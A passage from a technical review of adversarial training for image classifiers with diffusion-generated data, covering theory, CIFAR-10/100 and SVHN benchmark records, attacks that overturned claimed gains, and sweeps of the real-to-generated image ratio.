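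| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, is a common way to enlarge a dataset. Its images stay close to the training images, which may be why it barely improves robustness. DDPM images are about as close to test images as to training images, and they come nearest to the ideal of one third each. Robust accuracy rises with both measures. FID ranks the top two generators in the wrong order, rating StyleGAN2 (2.57) better than DDPM (3.15).

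The group advises treating these numbers with caution because distance between Inception features is a rough measure of similarity. The table also covers only five generators, which differ in many ways, so it cannot show that complementarity causes the gain.

### A bound on the loss from using a generator

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked how much robustness a classifier loses when it moves from generated images to real ones. They measure robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

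$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x, x')\Big]$$

Here h is the classifier, D the distribution of images and d a distance such as the ℓ∞ norm. An image that h already misclassifies counts as zero.

To compare the real distribution D with the generator's distribution D̃, they match real images to generated images of the same class so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. This smallest average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd. Their main theorem is

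$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D, \tilde{D})$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated image is at distance r from the nearest error and s from its real partner, the real image is at most r + s from that error. Averaging over all pairs, in both directions, gives the theorem. The theorem holds for every classifier and assumes only that the classes are equally frequent in both distributions. The bound is tight, because for any classifier one can construct a generator that reaches it by moving each image part of the way toward its nearest error.

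A network trained on 50,000 images loses robustness on new images because it has seen so few. Training on unlimited generated images removes most of this loss on the generator's distribution, but that distribution differs from the real one, which adds a new loss that the theorem bounds by cwd. Generated images help if the new loss is smaller than the old one. Sehwag and colleagues bound only the new loss and leave the other to earlier work, so the theorem doesn't show which is larger. The bound is also useful only if cwd is small. A robust CIFAR-10 classifier's average distance to an error is on the order of 8/255, so the theorem gives no guarantee if generated images differ from their real partners by more than that.

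Computing cwd from samples is hard, so the group devised a substitute, ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both, and record how fast its accuracy falls toward 50% as the attack limit grows. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line, and a smaller area indicates closer distributions. They prove that cwd is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore proves that a generator is far from the real distribution, but a small one does not prove that it is close, which would be more useful.

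The group trained a separate ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, without any originals, and ARC correctly predicted the order of their robust accuracies. DDPM came first, with an ARC of 0.06 and 53.1% robust accuracy. StyleGAN was second, with 0.32 and 45.0%, although it had the best FID. Without an attacker, a ResNet-18 could tell DDPM images from real ones 98.3% of the time, but very small alterations made this almost impossible. Generated images differ from photographs in ways that a classifier can detect, but these differences are smaller than the changes a classifier learns to ignore during robust training.

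The most direct answer to the objection comes from the same experiment. The ResNet-18 reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 originals, 4.4 points lower than when trained on DDPM images alone. The DDPM and the classifier that labeled its images had learned only from those originals, so the originals must have contained information that adversarial training on them did not use.

### Where the gain could come from

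Xing and colleagues give the clearest account of what this unused information might be. They analyze linear and logistic regression, where they can calculate the trained model's error almost exactly for large datasets. They split this error into one part that comes from mistakes in the pseudo-labels and another that comes from the difference between generated and real inputs.

In ordinary training, pseudo-labeled data is useless in their setting. A model trained on endless examples with labels from an earlier model only reproduces the earlier model, mistakes included. Adversarial training is different because the best robust model depends on more than the relation between inputs and labels. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, it is

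$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \alpha_\varepsilon \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\, \theta_0$$

where θ₀ is the best ordinary model, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and α_ε is a positive number that depends on the attack limit. The formula shrinks the coefficients, most strongly in directions in which the inputs vary little. To find the robust model, one therefore has to know how the inputs are distributed, and unlabeled inputs are enough to learn that.

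This explains why extra real images help, but a generator has to estimate Σ from the same training set. In the paper's example, the generator is built on the assumption that variables far apart in the list are nearly uncorrelated. It can therefore estimate Σ much more accurately than the raw sample covariance does, and the generator cost becomes negligible compared with the label cost. The usual adversarial training objective has no obvious place for such an assumption. The data-processing inequality still holds, since the additional knowledge comes from the generator's design, much as it came from rounding in Schmidt's second model.

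The analysis also suggests why blurry Gaussian images help a little. Adding a few generated samples, or more with a low weight, makes the trained model less dependent on chance features of the training set. With too many, the generator's systematic errors dominate. The best mixture in the Gaussian experiment had only 20% generated images, which fits this pattern.

The assumptions are restrictive, however. The models are linear, the theorems cover only ℓ2 attacks, and the main theorem requires a generator that is independent of the training set, which the recipe's generator never is. The sparse-covariance example drops the independence requirement, but only for a Gaussian generator. The main experiment with neural networks uses held-out airplane and car photographs in place of images from a perfect generator, and photographs of other classes in place of images from a poor one, so it cannot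 test whether a generator can add anything to its own training set.

Later work has extended the analysis but still assumes an ideal generator. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) considers data with about as many dimensions as labeled examples, and assumes unlimited inputs from the true distribution. It finds that the most accurate model does not always produce the best pseudo-labels. In a simulation with 50 examples and 200 dimensions, the best ordinary model had almost no penalty on large coefficients, but the best penalty for producing pseudo-labels rose from near zero to about 1 at ε = 0.3 and about 3 at ε = 0.5. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks and finds that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty of this kind.

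Theorists have also studied synthetic data apart from adversarial training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a bound for training on synthetic samples first and then on real ones, with the result of the first stage as the starting point for the second. The recipe for robust classifiers instead mixes real and synthetic images in every batch.

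### What the theory leaves unexplained

None of these results predicts how much robustness a particular generator will add. Researchers have had to measure it, as in the comparison of sampling steps, or fit curves to many training runs. The theorems either take the generator's distribution as given or assume a form for it, such as a Gaussian with a sparse covariance matrix, which is far simpler than the distribution of a diffusion model trained on 50,000 photographs.

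The largest gap concerns memorization. One can write down the denoiser that makes a diffusion model's training error as small as possible. For training images x₁, …, x_N and a noisy image z at noise level σ, it is

$$D^*(z;\sigma) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is an average of the training images, weighted toward those closest to z. As the noise falls, the single nearest image takes nearly all the weight, so sampling ends at a copy of a training image. A generator that reached the minimum of its training loss would therefore return only the original 50,000 images, and the objection would be right. Diffusion models produce new images only because real networks do not reach that minimum. The network's structure presumably makes some errors more likely than others, and the likely ones happen to produce images that resemble real photographs.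 This would be the counterpart of the sparse-covariance assumption, but the theorems above do not cover it.

The nearest-neighbor measurements also don't settle how much the generators copy. DDPM images are not clearly closer to the training set than to the test set, as they would be if the model copied wholesale. But Gowal's group compared them with only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so four out of five copies would have had no original in the sample. If a generator copied 5% of its output, the gap between the training and test shares would widen by only about one percentage point, and chance can produce gaps of nearly that size.

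## Benchmark records on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Theory cannot predict how much robustness a generator will add, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. The best-known evidence is the series of benchmark records. On CIFAR-10, the highest robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under attack) without external data rose from 57.14% in 2020 to about 75% in 2025. Every such record since early 2021 has used images from a diffusion model.

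### The sequence of records

The table gives the main steps for four benchmarks. The ℓ2 benchmark limits perturbations to 128/255, or about 0.5, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Rows marked "real photographs" use external data and are included for comparison.

| Benchmark | Year | Extra images | Pool | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2020 | None | – | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
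| | 2021 | Real photographs | – | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| | 2021 | DDPM | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| | 2023 | EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| | 2024 | Discriminator Guidance | 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | 2025 | EDM | 50 million | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2020 | None | – | WRN-70-16 | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| | 2021 | Real photographs | – | WRN-70-16 | 95.74% | 82.32% |
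| | 2021 | DDPM | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 92.41% | 80.42% |
| | 2023 | EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.86% |
| | 2025 | EDM | 50 million | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 2020 | None | – | WRN-70-16 | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| | 2020 | Real photographs | – | WRN-70-16 | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| | 2021 | DDPM | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| | 2023 | EDM | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
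| | 2025 | EDM | 50 million | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 2021 | None | – | WRN-28-10 | 92.87% | 56.83% |
| | 2021 | DDPM | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 94.39% | 61.09% |
| | 2023 | EDM | 50 million | WRN-28-10 | 95.56% | 64.01% |

The 2025 rows come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small patches, here two pixels wide, and relates every patch to every other. ViT-L/2 has 302 million parameters, slightly more than WRN-70-16.

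These results are not on the public leaderboard, so its maintainers have not evaluated them, although Wu's group did use AutoAttack. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 figure as 74.94% in one place and 74.97% in others, a difference of three test images.

In April 2026, the 2024 network still led the plain networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board, with 73.71%. The board listed 98 adversarially robust models, the same number that Bunzel counted in July, so it had probably not changed in between. The 2023 network of Wang and colleagues still led the CIFAR-100 board. The same group trained a separate WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes. That network leads the ℓ2 table in the copy of the leaderboard on PyPI, the public index of Python software, with a robust accuracy of 84.97%, compared with 84.86% in the paper.

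The 64.01% for SVHN was the record as of 2023. SVHN has no official leaderboard that would show whether anyone has passed it since.

### Generated images against real photographs

In early 2021, real photographs were still clearly better training data than diffusion-generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 66.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with photographs, compared with 64.20% when trained with a million DDPM images. The difference in clean accuracy was larger, at 92.23% against 88.54%. An even bigger network, WRN-106-16, reached only 64.58% robust accuracy with the DDPM images.

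Later that year, Gowal and colleagues increased the pool to 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.10% robust accuracy, almost closing the gap. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

Generated images overtook real ones in 2023, when the network that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million EDM images reached 70.69% robust accuracy. They compare this with 66.58% for the best network trained on photographs, measured under AutoAttack alone. The table lists 66.56% for that network because it uses a slightly stronger attack. Clean accuracy was now higher too, by about one point. The lead in robust accuracy was 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 points under the ℓ2 attack, where the older network still had very slightly higher clean accuracy.

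On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million EDM images reached 67.31%, beating the best photograph-trained network even though it had only about a seventh as many parameters. Beating that network required enough images or enough training. A WRN-70-16 trained on one million EDM images for 400 epochs fell short at 65.54%, but reached 67.92% with five million images and 800 epochs. On CIFAR-100, one million images and 400 epochs were enough to beat the best photograph-trained network, by 38.69% to 36.88%.

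The records show that training on a large supply of good generated images works better than training on the real images that researchers had. They don't show that a generated image is more useful than a photograph. The photographs came from a fixed collection that is now offline, and the best single network trained on them still dates from March 2021. Generators kept improving after that, and the pools of generated images grew to many times the half million photographs that Carmon's group had used.

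These results don't allow such a comparison for SVHN. The natural comparison would be with the dataset's extra photographs, but Carmon and colleagues tested them under an attack half the size of the one in the table.

### What changed from one record to the next

A benchmark record is a comparison between two training runs that wasn't designed as an experiment, so how much we can learn from it depends on what else changed between the runs.

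The step from 66.10% to 70.69% is the most informative in the CIFAR-10 series because both runs used WRN-70-16, a batch size of 1,024 and 2,000 epochs. The later run used half as many generated images. The two runs differed mainly in the generator and the source of the labels, so better images or better labels probably explain the 4.6-point gain.

A smaller-scale comparison supports this. With one million images, 800 epochs and the same batch size, WRN-28-10 scored 60.73% with DDPM images and 63.96% with EDM images. Wang's group also dropped CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another, so even here the images were not the only change.

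On CIFAR-100, the labels may have mattered more. The classifier that labeled the DDPM images was right on only about 80% of real test images, whereas EDM received the class as an input. Replacing one million DDPM images with one million EDM images raised the clean accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 62.41% to 68.06% and its robust accuracy from 32.06% to 35.65%, even though the EDM run was half as long. Wrong labels should hurt clean accuracy in particular, since the stability term of TRADES does not use labels. But the CIFAR-100 images also improved a lot, so it is unclear from these records how much of the gain came from better labels and how much from better images.

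The SVHN results show that a better FID can add little robustness. EDM improved on DDPM's FID more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but with a million images and the same number of epochs, robust accuracy rose by only 0.76 points, to 61.85%. A further 2.16 points came with a pool of 50 million images, twice the epochs and twice the batch size. The share of real images had also changed, from 40% with DDPM to 20% with EDM.

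The 2024 record is much harder to interpret because Bartoldson and colleagues made several changes at once. They changed the generator, made the pool of generated images six times as large, used a bigger network, lowered the share of real images and trained on 500 million image presentations instead of 100 million. They used fitted scaling laws to help choose the sizes.

Another of their networks, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% with about as much computation as the 2023 run. So less than one point of the three-point gain came without extra computation, and the rest came with a larger network and a much longer run.

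For the 2025 record, Wu and colleagues went back to the 50 million EDM images that Wang's group had released in 2023, although the 2024 pool was six times as large and had a better FID. Their training run used 500 million image presentations, 20% of which were of real images. The other 400 million were drawn from the pool of 50 million, so each generated image appeared about eight times, compared with fewer than two in the 2023 run.

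ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, about 1.5 points above WRN-70-16 trained on the same pool for the same number of epochs. Training for 10,000 epochs raised this to almost 75%. The first gain came from the different network and its training settings, and the second came from longer training. Neither came from better images, so the order of the records can't be used to rank generators.

### Small differences and single runs

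Most of these figures come from one training run each. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, and their standard deviation of 0.12 points comes from one of their smaller runs. Huang and colleagues repeated their own CIFAR-10 runs and report spreads between 0.03 and 0.20 points under the attack used in training. Nobody has published a spread for the largest record runs, but if it is similar, chance cannot explain gains of three or four points.

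Smaller steps deserve more suspicion. Later in 2023, a modified residual network called RaWRN-70-16 raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07% with the same 50 million images. This is a difference of 38 test images. If one drew a new set of 10,000 test images, the accuracy of a network at this level would typically move by about 0.46 points from the sampling alone. (The comparison between two networks would move less, since both would face the same new images.)

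Every CIFAR-10 record is measured on the same 10,000 test images. Researchers have compared architectures and settings on them for years, and some of the choices they kept may suit those images in particular. This would probably make the reported accuracies slightly too high without changing the ranking of results separated by larger gaps.

### Records that a stronger attack took away

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than any figure in the table above. It uses MeanSparse, which is added to an already trained network and requires no new adversarial training. MeanSparse inserts an operator that removes small variations of each internal feature around its average. The idea is to remove variations that an attacker needs but the network can largely do without.

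The operator also makes the network harder to attack by gradient. Where it flattens a feature, a small change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction. A known remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forward, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in the operator's place. With this change, the two PGD variants from AutoAttack did better than AutoAttack itself:

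| Benchmark and base network | Base network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network with MeanSparse scores lower than the network it started from. The same is true under the ℓ2 attack, where accuracy on the leaderboard is 84.33% with MeanSparse and 84.97% without. The apparent gains thus came from a weakness in the test. RobustBench orders its CIFAR-10 table by the strongest known attack, which puts MeanSparse second, but anyone who reads only the AutoAttack column will mistake it for the record.

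An entry from 2021 lost even more accuracy. It added a block based on differential equations to the network that Rebuffi's group had trained on photographs, and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Attacks prepared on the original network reduced the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%.

Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. In 2024, an attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 result from 42.67% to 42.66%, or one image, and the result for the smaller WRN-28-10 by six images. The April 2026 board lists no figure below the AutoAttack score for the leading plain networks on CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracies are still upper bounds, but other researchers have barely lowered them in several years of trying. The diffusion images may be part of the reason, since they change only the training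 data and leave the finished network as easy to attack by gradient as before.

### Failures that are not the network's fault

Changes within the 8/255 limit are supposed to leave an image's true label the same. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 attacked test images that their record network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence.

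By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had altered the object so that most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, as when a horse now looked like another animal. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, almost six points above the official figure.

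Only three people took part, all from the research team. They looked only at images the network had got wrong, so their correction could only raise its score. Still, it seems that any classifier that sees images as people do would get hundreds of the test images wrong, so the benchmark's true ceiling is well below 100%. Further gains near the top may therefore partly reflect agreement with labels that no longer fit the images.

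### Attacks the networks were not trained against

Each record covers only the threat model that the network was trained against. Huang and colleagues tested several of the networks behind the CIFAR-10 records under two other threat models. The networks below were all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and all figures except clean accuracies are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
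|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 78.58% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 87.17% | 63.96% | 66.72% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 88.38% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 89.71% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 89.71% | 71.07% | 68.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 91.10% | 71.31% | 72.00% |

An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can distribute its changes differently from the training attack. It can either shift about 250 of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 each, which the ℓ∞ limit would also allow, or shift a few values much further, up to 0.5 for a single value, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Training only on small changes spread over the whole picture does not expose the network to these larger, concentrated changes.

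Generated images help against the ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training. From the first row to the third, accuracy rises by 8 points under this attack and by 12 under the training attack. About two thirds of the improvement therefore seems to carry over, though this is a rough estimate because the networks differ slightly.

The pattern does not continue after that. WRN-70-16 is 3.4 points better than the smaller network under the training attack but slightly worse under the ℓ2 attack, at 69.78% compared with 70.25%. RaWRN-70-16 sets a new record under the training attack and loses another point under the ℓ2 attack. In Huang's repeated runs with generated images, the ℓ2 figures vary by 0.05 to 0.29 points, so the half-point drop to WRN-70-16 may be partly noise. It is safer to conclude that accuracy under the ℓ2 attack stopped rising while the record continued to improve. The network,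 the pool and the training schedule all changed together, so the table does not show which was responsible. Large pools do not always have this effect, because ViT-B/2 used the same 50 million images and is better than all of the others on every measure.

Even the best of these networks is far less robust to ℓ2 attacks than one trained against them. Wang's group trained WRN-70-16 against ℓ2 changes on 50 million images and reached 84.86% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, 15 points more than the same architecture with ℓ∞ training. Someone who needs protection against both kinds of change therefore cannot rely on the ℓ∞ record.

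The leaderboard has a separate table for CIFAR-10 images damaged by common corruptions, such as noise and blur, rather than by an attacker. According to the copy on PyPI, an ordinary classifier gets 73.46% of the corrupted images right. Two of the networks that Rebuffi's group trained on real photographs get 82.82% after ℓ∞ training and 88.23% after ℓ2 training. None of the networks in that table trained on diffusion images, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether the later records also improved accuracy on corrupted images.

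## Experiments on the ratio of real to generated images

Between 2021 and 2024, the share of real images in record-setting CIFAR-10 runs fell from 30% to 12.5%, but too much else changed between those runs to isolate the effect of the share. Several groups have tested it more directly by training the same network on the same pool of images and changing only the share. When the generated images are good, a network trained only on them is more robust than one trained only on real images. Training on a mixture gives still better robustness, and the exact proportions hardly matter.

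### What the ratio controls

Because the length of an epoch is fixed, raising the real share replaces generated images with originals and leaves the cost of training unchanged. (An "original-to-generated ratio of 0.3" in this literature means three originals for every seven generated images, which is a real share of 30%.)

Original images come from the true distribution and have labels that people checked, whereas a generated image may be malformed or have the wrong label. But there are only 50,000 originals, so the network trains on each one many times. In a 400-epoch run on originals alone, each is used 400 times, changed only by cropping, mirroring and the attack. If 30% of the training samples are originals in a run of the same length, each original is used 120 times, and each image in a pool of one million generated images is used 14 times.

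Gowal and colleagues describe the choice of ratio as a trade-off between realism and complementarity, meaning how much the training images add to the original set. One can think of the mixture as the output of a single improved generator that sometimes returns an original image with its correct label. If 4.3% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, which is the error rate of the group's CIFAR-10 labeling classifier on real test images, then a batch with 30% real images has 3.0% wrong labels. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a drop from 20% to 14%. A higher share of real images therefore always makes the labels in a batch more accurate, but it also makes the batch more repetitive, and the theory does not determine the best balance.

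### The 2021 sweeps

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the first sweep on CIFAR-10, with a WRN-28-10 and a million images from each of three generators. They varied the share of real images from 0% to 100%, trained two networks at each setting, and kept the one that did better on validation images. Gowal's group added a fourth generator, StyleGAN2. At the best share for each generator, adding its images improved on training on real images alone, by between 1.07 points for VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, and 6.29 points for DDPM.

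The ends of the range show how much the generator matters. These are robust accuracies on real test images:

| Training images | DDPM | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 originals only | 54.44% | 54.44% |
| Best mixture | 60.73% | 55.99% |
| 1 million generated images only | 58.43% | 43.34% |

Replacing all the real images with DDPM images raised robust accuracy by four points, and mixing the real images back in added another 2.3 points. Replacing them all with images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, lowered robust accuracy by 11 points.

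Gowal's group also took the networks trained only on generated images and tested each on 10,000 new images from the same generator. The DDPM-trained network reached about 64%, 5.74 points more than on real images. The BigGAN-trained network reached about 95%, more than 50 points above its result on real images. BigGAN's images are apparently too easy and too similar, so a network can become very robust on them without becoming robust on photographs. Training on a mixture of BigGAN images and original images still worked slightly better than training on the originals alone.

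The best share of real images also differed by generator. The two DeepMind papers used 30% with DDPM, whereas 80% worked best with the blurry Gaussian images. This fits the trade-off, since a batch needs more real images to make up for a worse generator.

DDPM images also helped on other datasets. For example, the best mixture raised robust accuracy from 28.75% to 31.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN. For SVHN, the group used 40% real images. This share may be higher because SVHN has almost 50% more real images than CIFAR-10, so each one is sampled less often at any given share, but nobody has tested this.

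A sweep for clean accuracy can favor different generated images than a sweep for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points and DDPM images by up to 2.05, but DDPM images gave much better robust accuracy.

### The 2023 sweeps, and how much the choice matters

Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 sweep with a million EDM images. Both clean and robust accuracy were highest at 30% real images, and training on only the generated images again beat training on only the originals.

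For larger pools they compared only two shares, 20% and 30%, using five million images and three training setups:

| Batch size and epochs | Clean, 20% real | Clean, 30% real | Robust, 20% real | Robust, 30% real | Robust difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 400 | 91.15% | 91.07% | 64.25% | 64.05% | 0.20 |
| 1,024, 800 | 91.87% | 91.72% | 65.53% | 65.40% | 0.13 |
| 2,048, 1,600 | 92.16% | 91.88% | 66.34% | 66.29% | 0.05 |

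Wang's group describes the 20% share as consistently better. It gave higher robust accuracy in all three comparisons, but only by 5 to 20 of the 10,000 test images. The group's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points (0.12 × √2). Even the largest gap, 0.20 points, could therefore easily be chance.

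The three wins for 20% are also weak evidence, because they would happen one time in eight even if the two shares were equally good. The average difference is 0.13 points, and telling a difference that small from zero with reasonable confidence would take about eight runs at each share. This estimate assumes that the spread is the same in all three setups, but the group measured it only for the shortest, with one million images.

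The other settings in the table matter far more than the share. Robust accuracy rose by more than two points at either share between the first row and the last, which used a larger batch and four times as many epochs. This gain is about ten times the largest difference between the shares.

It would make sense for a larger pool to favor a smaller share of real images. With five million generated images instead of one million, each comes up a fifth as often, so drawing more of them causes less repetition. But the group did not report testing shares of 10% or 0% with this pool, and it used 20% with pools of 20 and 50 million images without reporting a new sweep. The 20% share in the best-known recipe is a reasonable choice that worked, but a different share might do as well or better.

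### Smaller shares but more repetitions

Bartoldson and colleagues lowered the share of original images further in 2024, to one for every seven generated images. They say they included originals to raise the quality of the training data, but do not report a sweep that led to this ratio.

It would be easy to conclude that originals were becoming less important. Counting how often each image came up gives a different impression:

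| Run | Generated pool | Real share | Uses of each original | Average uses of each generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 30% | 240 | 28 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 20% | 400 | 1.6 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 12.5% | 1,250 | 1.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million | 20% | 2,000 | 8 |

The share of real images fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but training became so much longer that each real image came up five times as often. A real image came up about nine times as often as a generated one in 2021 and about 860 times as often in 2024. The 2025 record went back to a 20% share of real images, so the decline was not steady.

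If every image had equal weight, real images would make up less than 0.02% of the training mix with a pool of 300 million. Researchers have always given real images far more weight than that, but the sweeps support this only for pools of about a million images, where a 30% share of real images gave better results than generated images alone.

### Training without any originals

Bartoldson's group also trained one large network entirely on generated images. They used 100 million from each of their three best generators and showed the network each image once. The network reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, compared with 70.69% and 93.25% for the 2023 record, which had used real images. The group also used only generated images in the training runs for its scaling laws, because it wanted each additional image to be new.

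The 71.7% result shows that a network can become very robust without training on any original images, but not that originals are useless at this scale. The run used different generators from the 2023 record and three times as many image presentations. Settling the question would require an otherwise identical run with originals mixed in, which Bartoldson and colleagues do not report. The only clear measurement of what originals add is still the 2.3-point gain from 2021, with a million DDPM images. Better generators and larger pools may have reduced that gain, but nobody has published an equivalent measurement for them.

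"Without originals" also applies only to the classifier's training, since all three generators had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set.

Real images still work better than generated ones for ordinary training. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the best classifier trained only on diffusion-generated CIFAR-10 images reached 91.6% accuracy on real test images, compared with 92.5% for one trained on real images. In adversarial training, generated images work better than real ones, even when they come from the older DDPM model. This agrees with the finding of Carmon's group that extra images matter much more for adversarial training than for ordinary training.

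### Evidence from other kinds of training

Certified training provides a partial check because it is a different way to make a classifier robust. A certified classifier is mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer for a particular image after any change within the limit. One way to get this guarantee is to restrict how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added the EDM images from Wang's group to the training data for four such methods in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. In a preliminary experiment, a mix with 30% real images worked best.

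Altstidl and colleagues then varied the share of generated images for two of the methods. Clean accuracy stopped improving once 60% of the images were generated, and certified accuracy once 70% were. Training on generated images alone gave better results than training on originals alone in every case. They warn that even small changes, such as a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by half a point to a full point. Their result is therefore better evidence for a broad range around 30% original images than for exactly 30%. It is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because it used the same images.

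Later work on certified training has used similar proportions. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes batches of 256 original and 768 generated images (25% real) for the CIFAR datasets, a ratio taken from earlier work. For ImageNet, it describes batches with equal numbers of original and generated images.

The newer studies that do vary the ratio mostly concern other goals. Their results suggest that the best share depends on the rest of the recipe:

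- *Beyond Real Data* (2025) examines ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with as few as 500 real images. More real images always improved accuracy, but the effect of mixing in generated ones depended on their quality.
- *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) examines resistance to image damage such as noise and blur. Generated images helped consistently, but they helped less when training already used other augmentation. Giving images the texture of paintings or other pictures seemed to raise the share of generated images that training could use.

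All of the adversarial sweeps also start from a full training set. A practitioner with only 5,000 labeled photographs would have fewer originals and a worse generator, and these two changes push the best share in opposite directions. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) varies the fraction of real images available to both the generator and the classifier, and separately varies how many generated images to add. Repeating that experiment with adversarial training would be more useful than another comparison of 20% and 30%.

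Nobody appears to have published an adversarial training study that changes the share of real images during training. For example, training could start with mostly generated images and finish with real ones, so that the last updates use the most reliable data. The closest work is *Diffusion Curriculum* (2024), which is not about adversarial training. It generates variations on real photographs and adjusts how closely they follow the photographs at each stage of training. This changes the generated images, so it doesn't show whether changing the share of real images would help.

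### Choosing a ratio

For a dataset like CIFAR-10 and a generator as good as EDM, 30% real images is a sensible starting point with a pool of about a million generated images, and 20% with a larger pool. Further tuning is unlikely to be worthwhile, because each trial requires a full adversarial training run and the same computation would probably help more if used to train one network for longer.

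The ratio of real to generated images should be chosen more carefully when the generator is weak or untested. An easy check is to compare the network's robustness on new generated images and on real validation images. If it is far more robust on the generated ones, as with BigGAN, the share of real images should go up. On TinyImageNet, Wang's group likewise used more real images with the generator that gave the less robust classifier.

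Someone who has generated images but cannot train on the original ones can still expect a robust classifier if the generator is good. They should keep some real images for validation, because the BigGAN-trained network would have looked excellent if tested only on generated images.

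## Experiments on the number of generated images

Record-setting runs on CIFAR-10 have used between one million and 300 million generated images. Experiments that vary only this number show that most of the benefit comes from the first million. Tens of millions more seem to add almost nothing, partly because the training runs in these experiments were too short to use them.

### Sweeps over the size of the pool

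Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 once without generated images and once with each of nine pools of EDM images. Each run lasted 400 epochs with a batch size of 512, and in the runs with generated images, 30% of the images in each epoch were real. An epoch was always 50,000 images, so all ten runs had the same amount of training.

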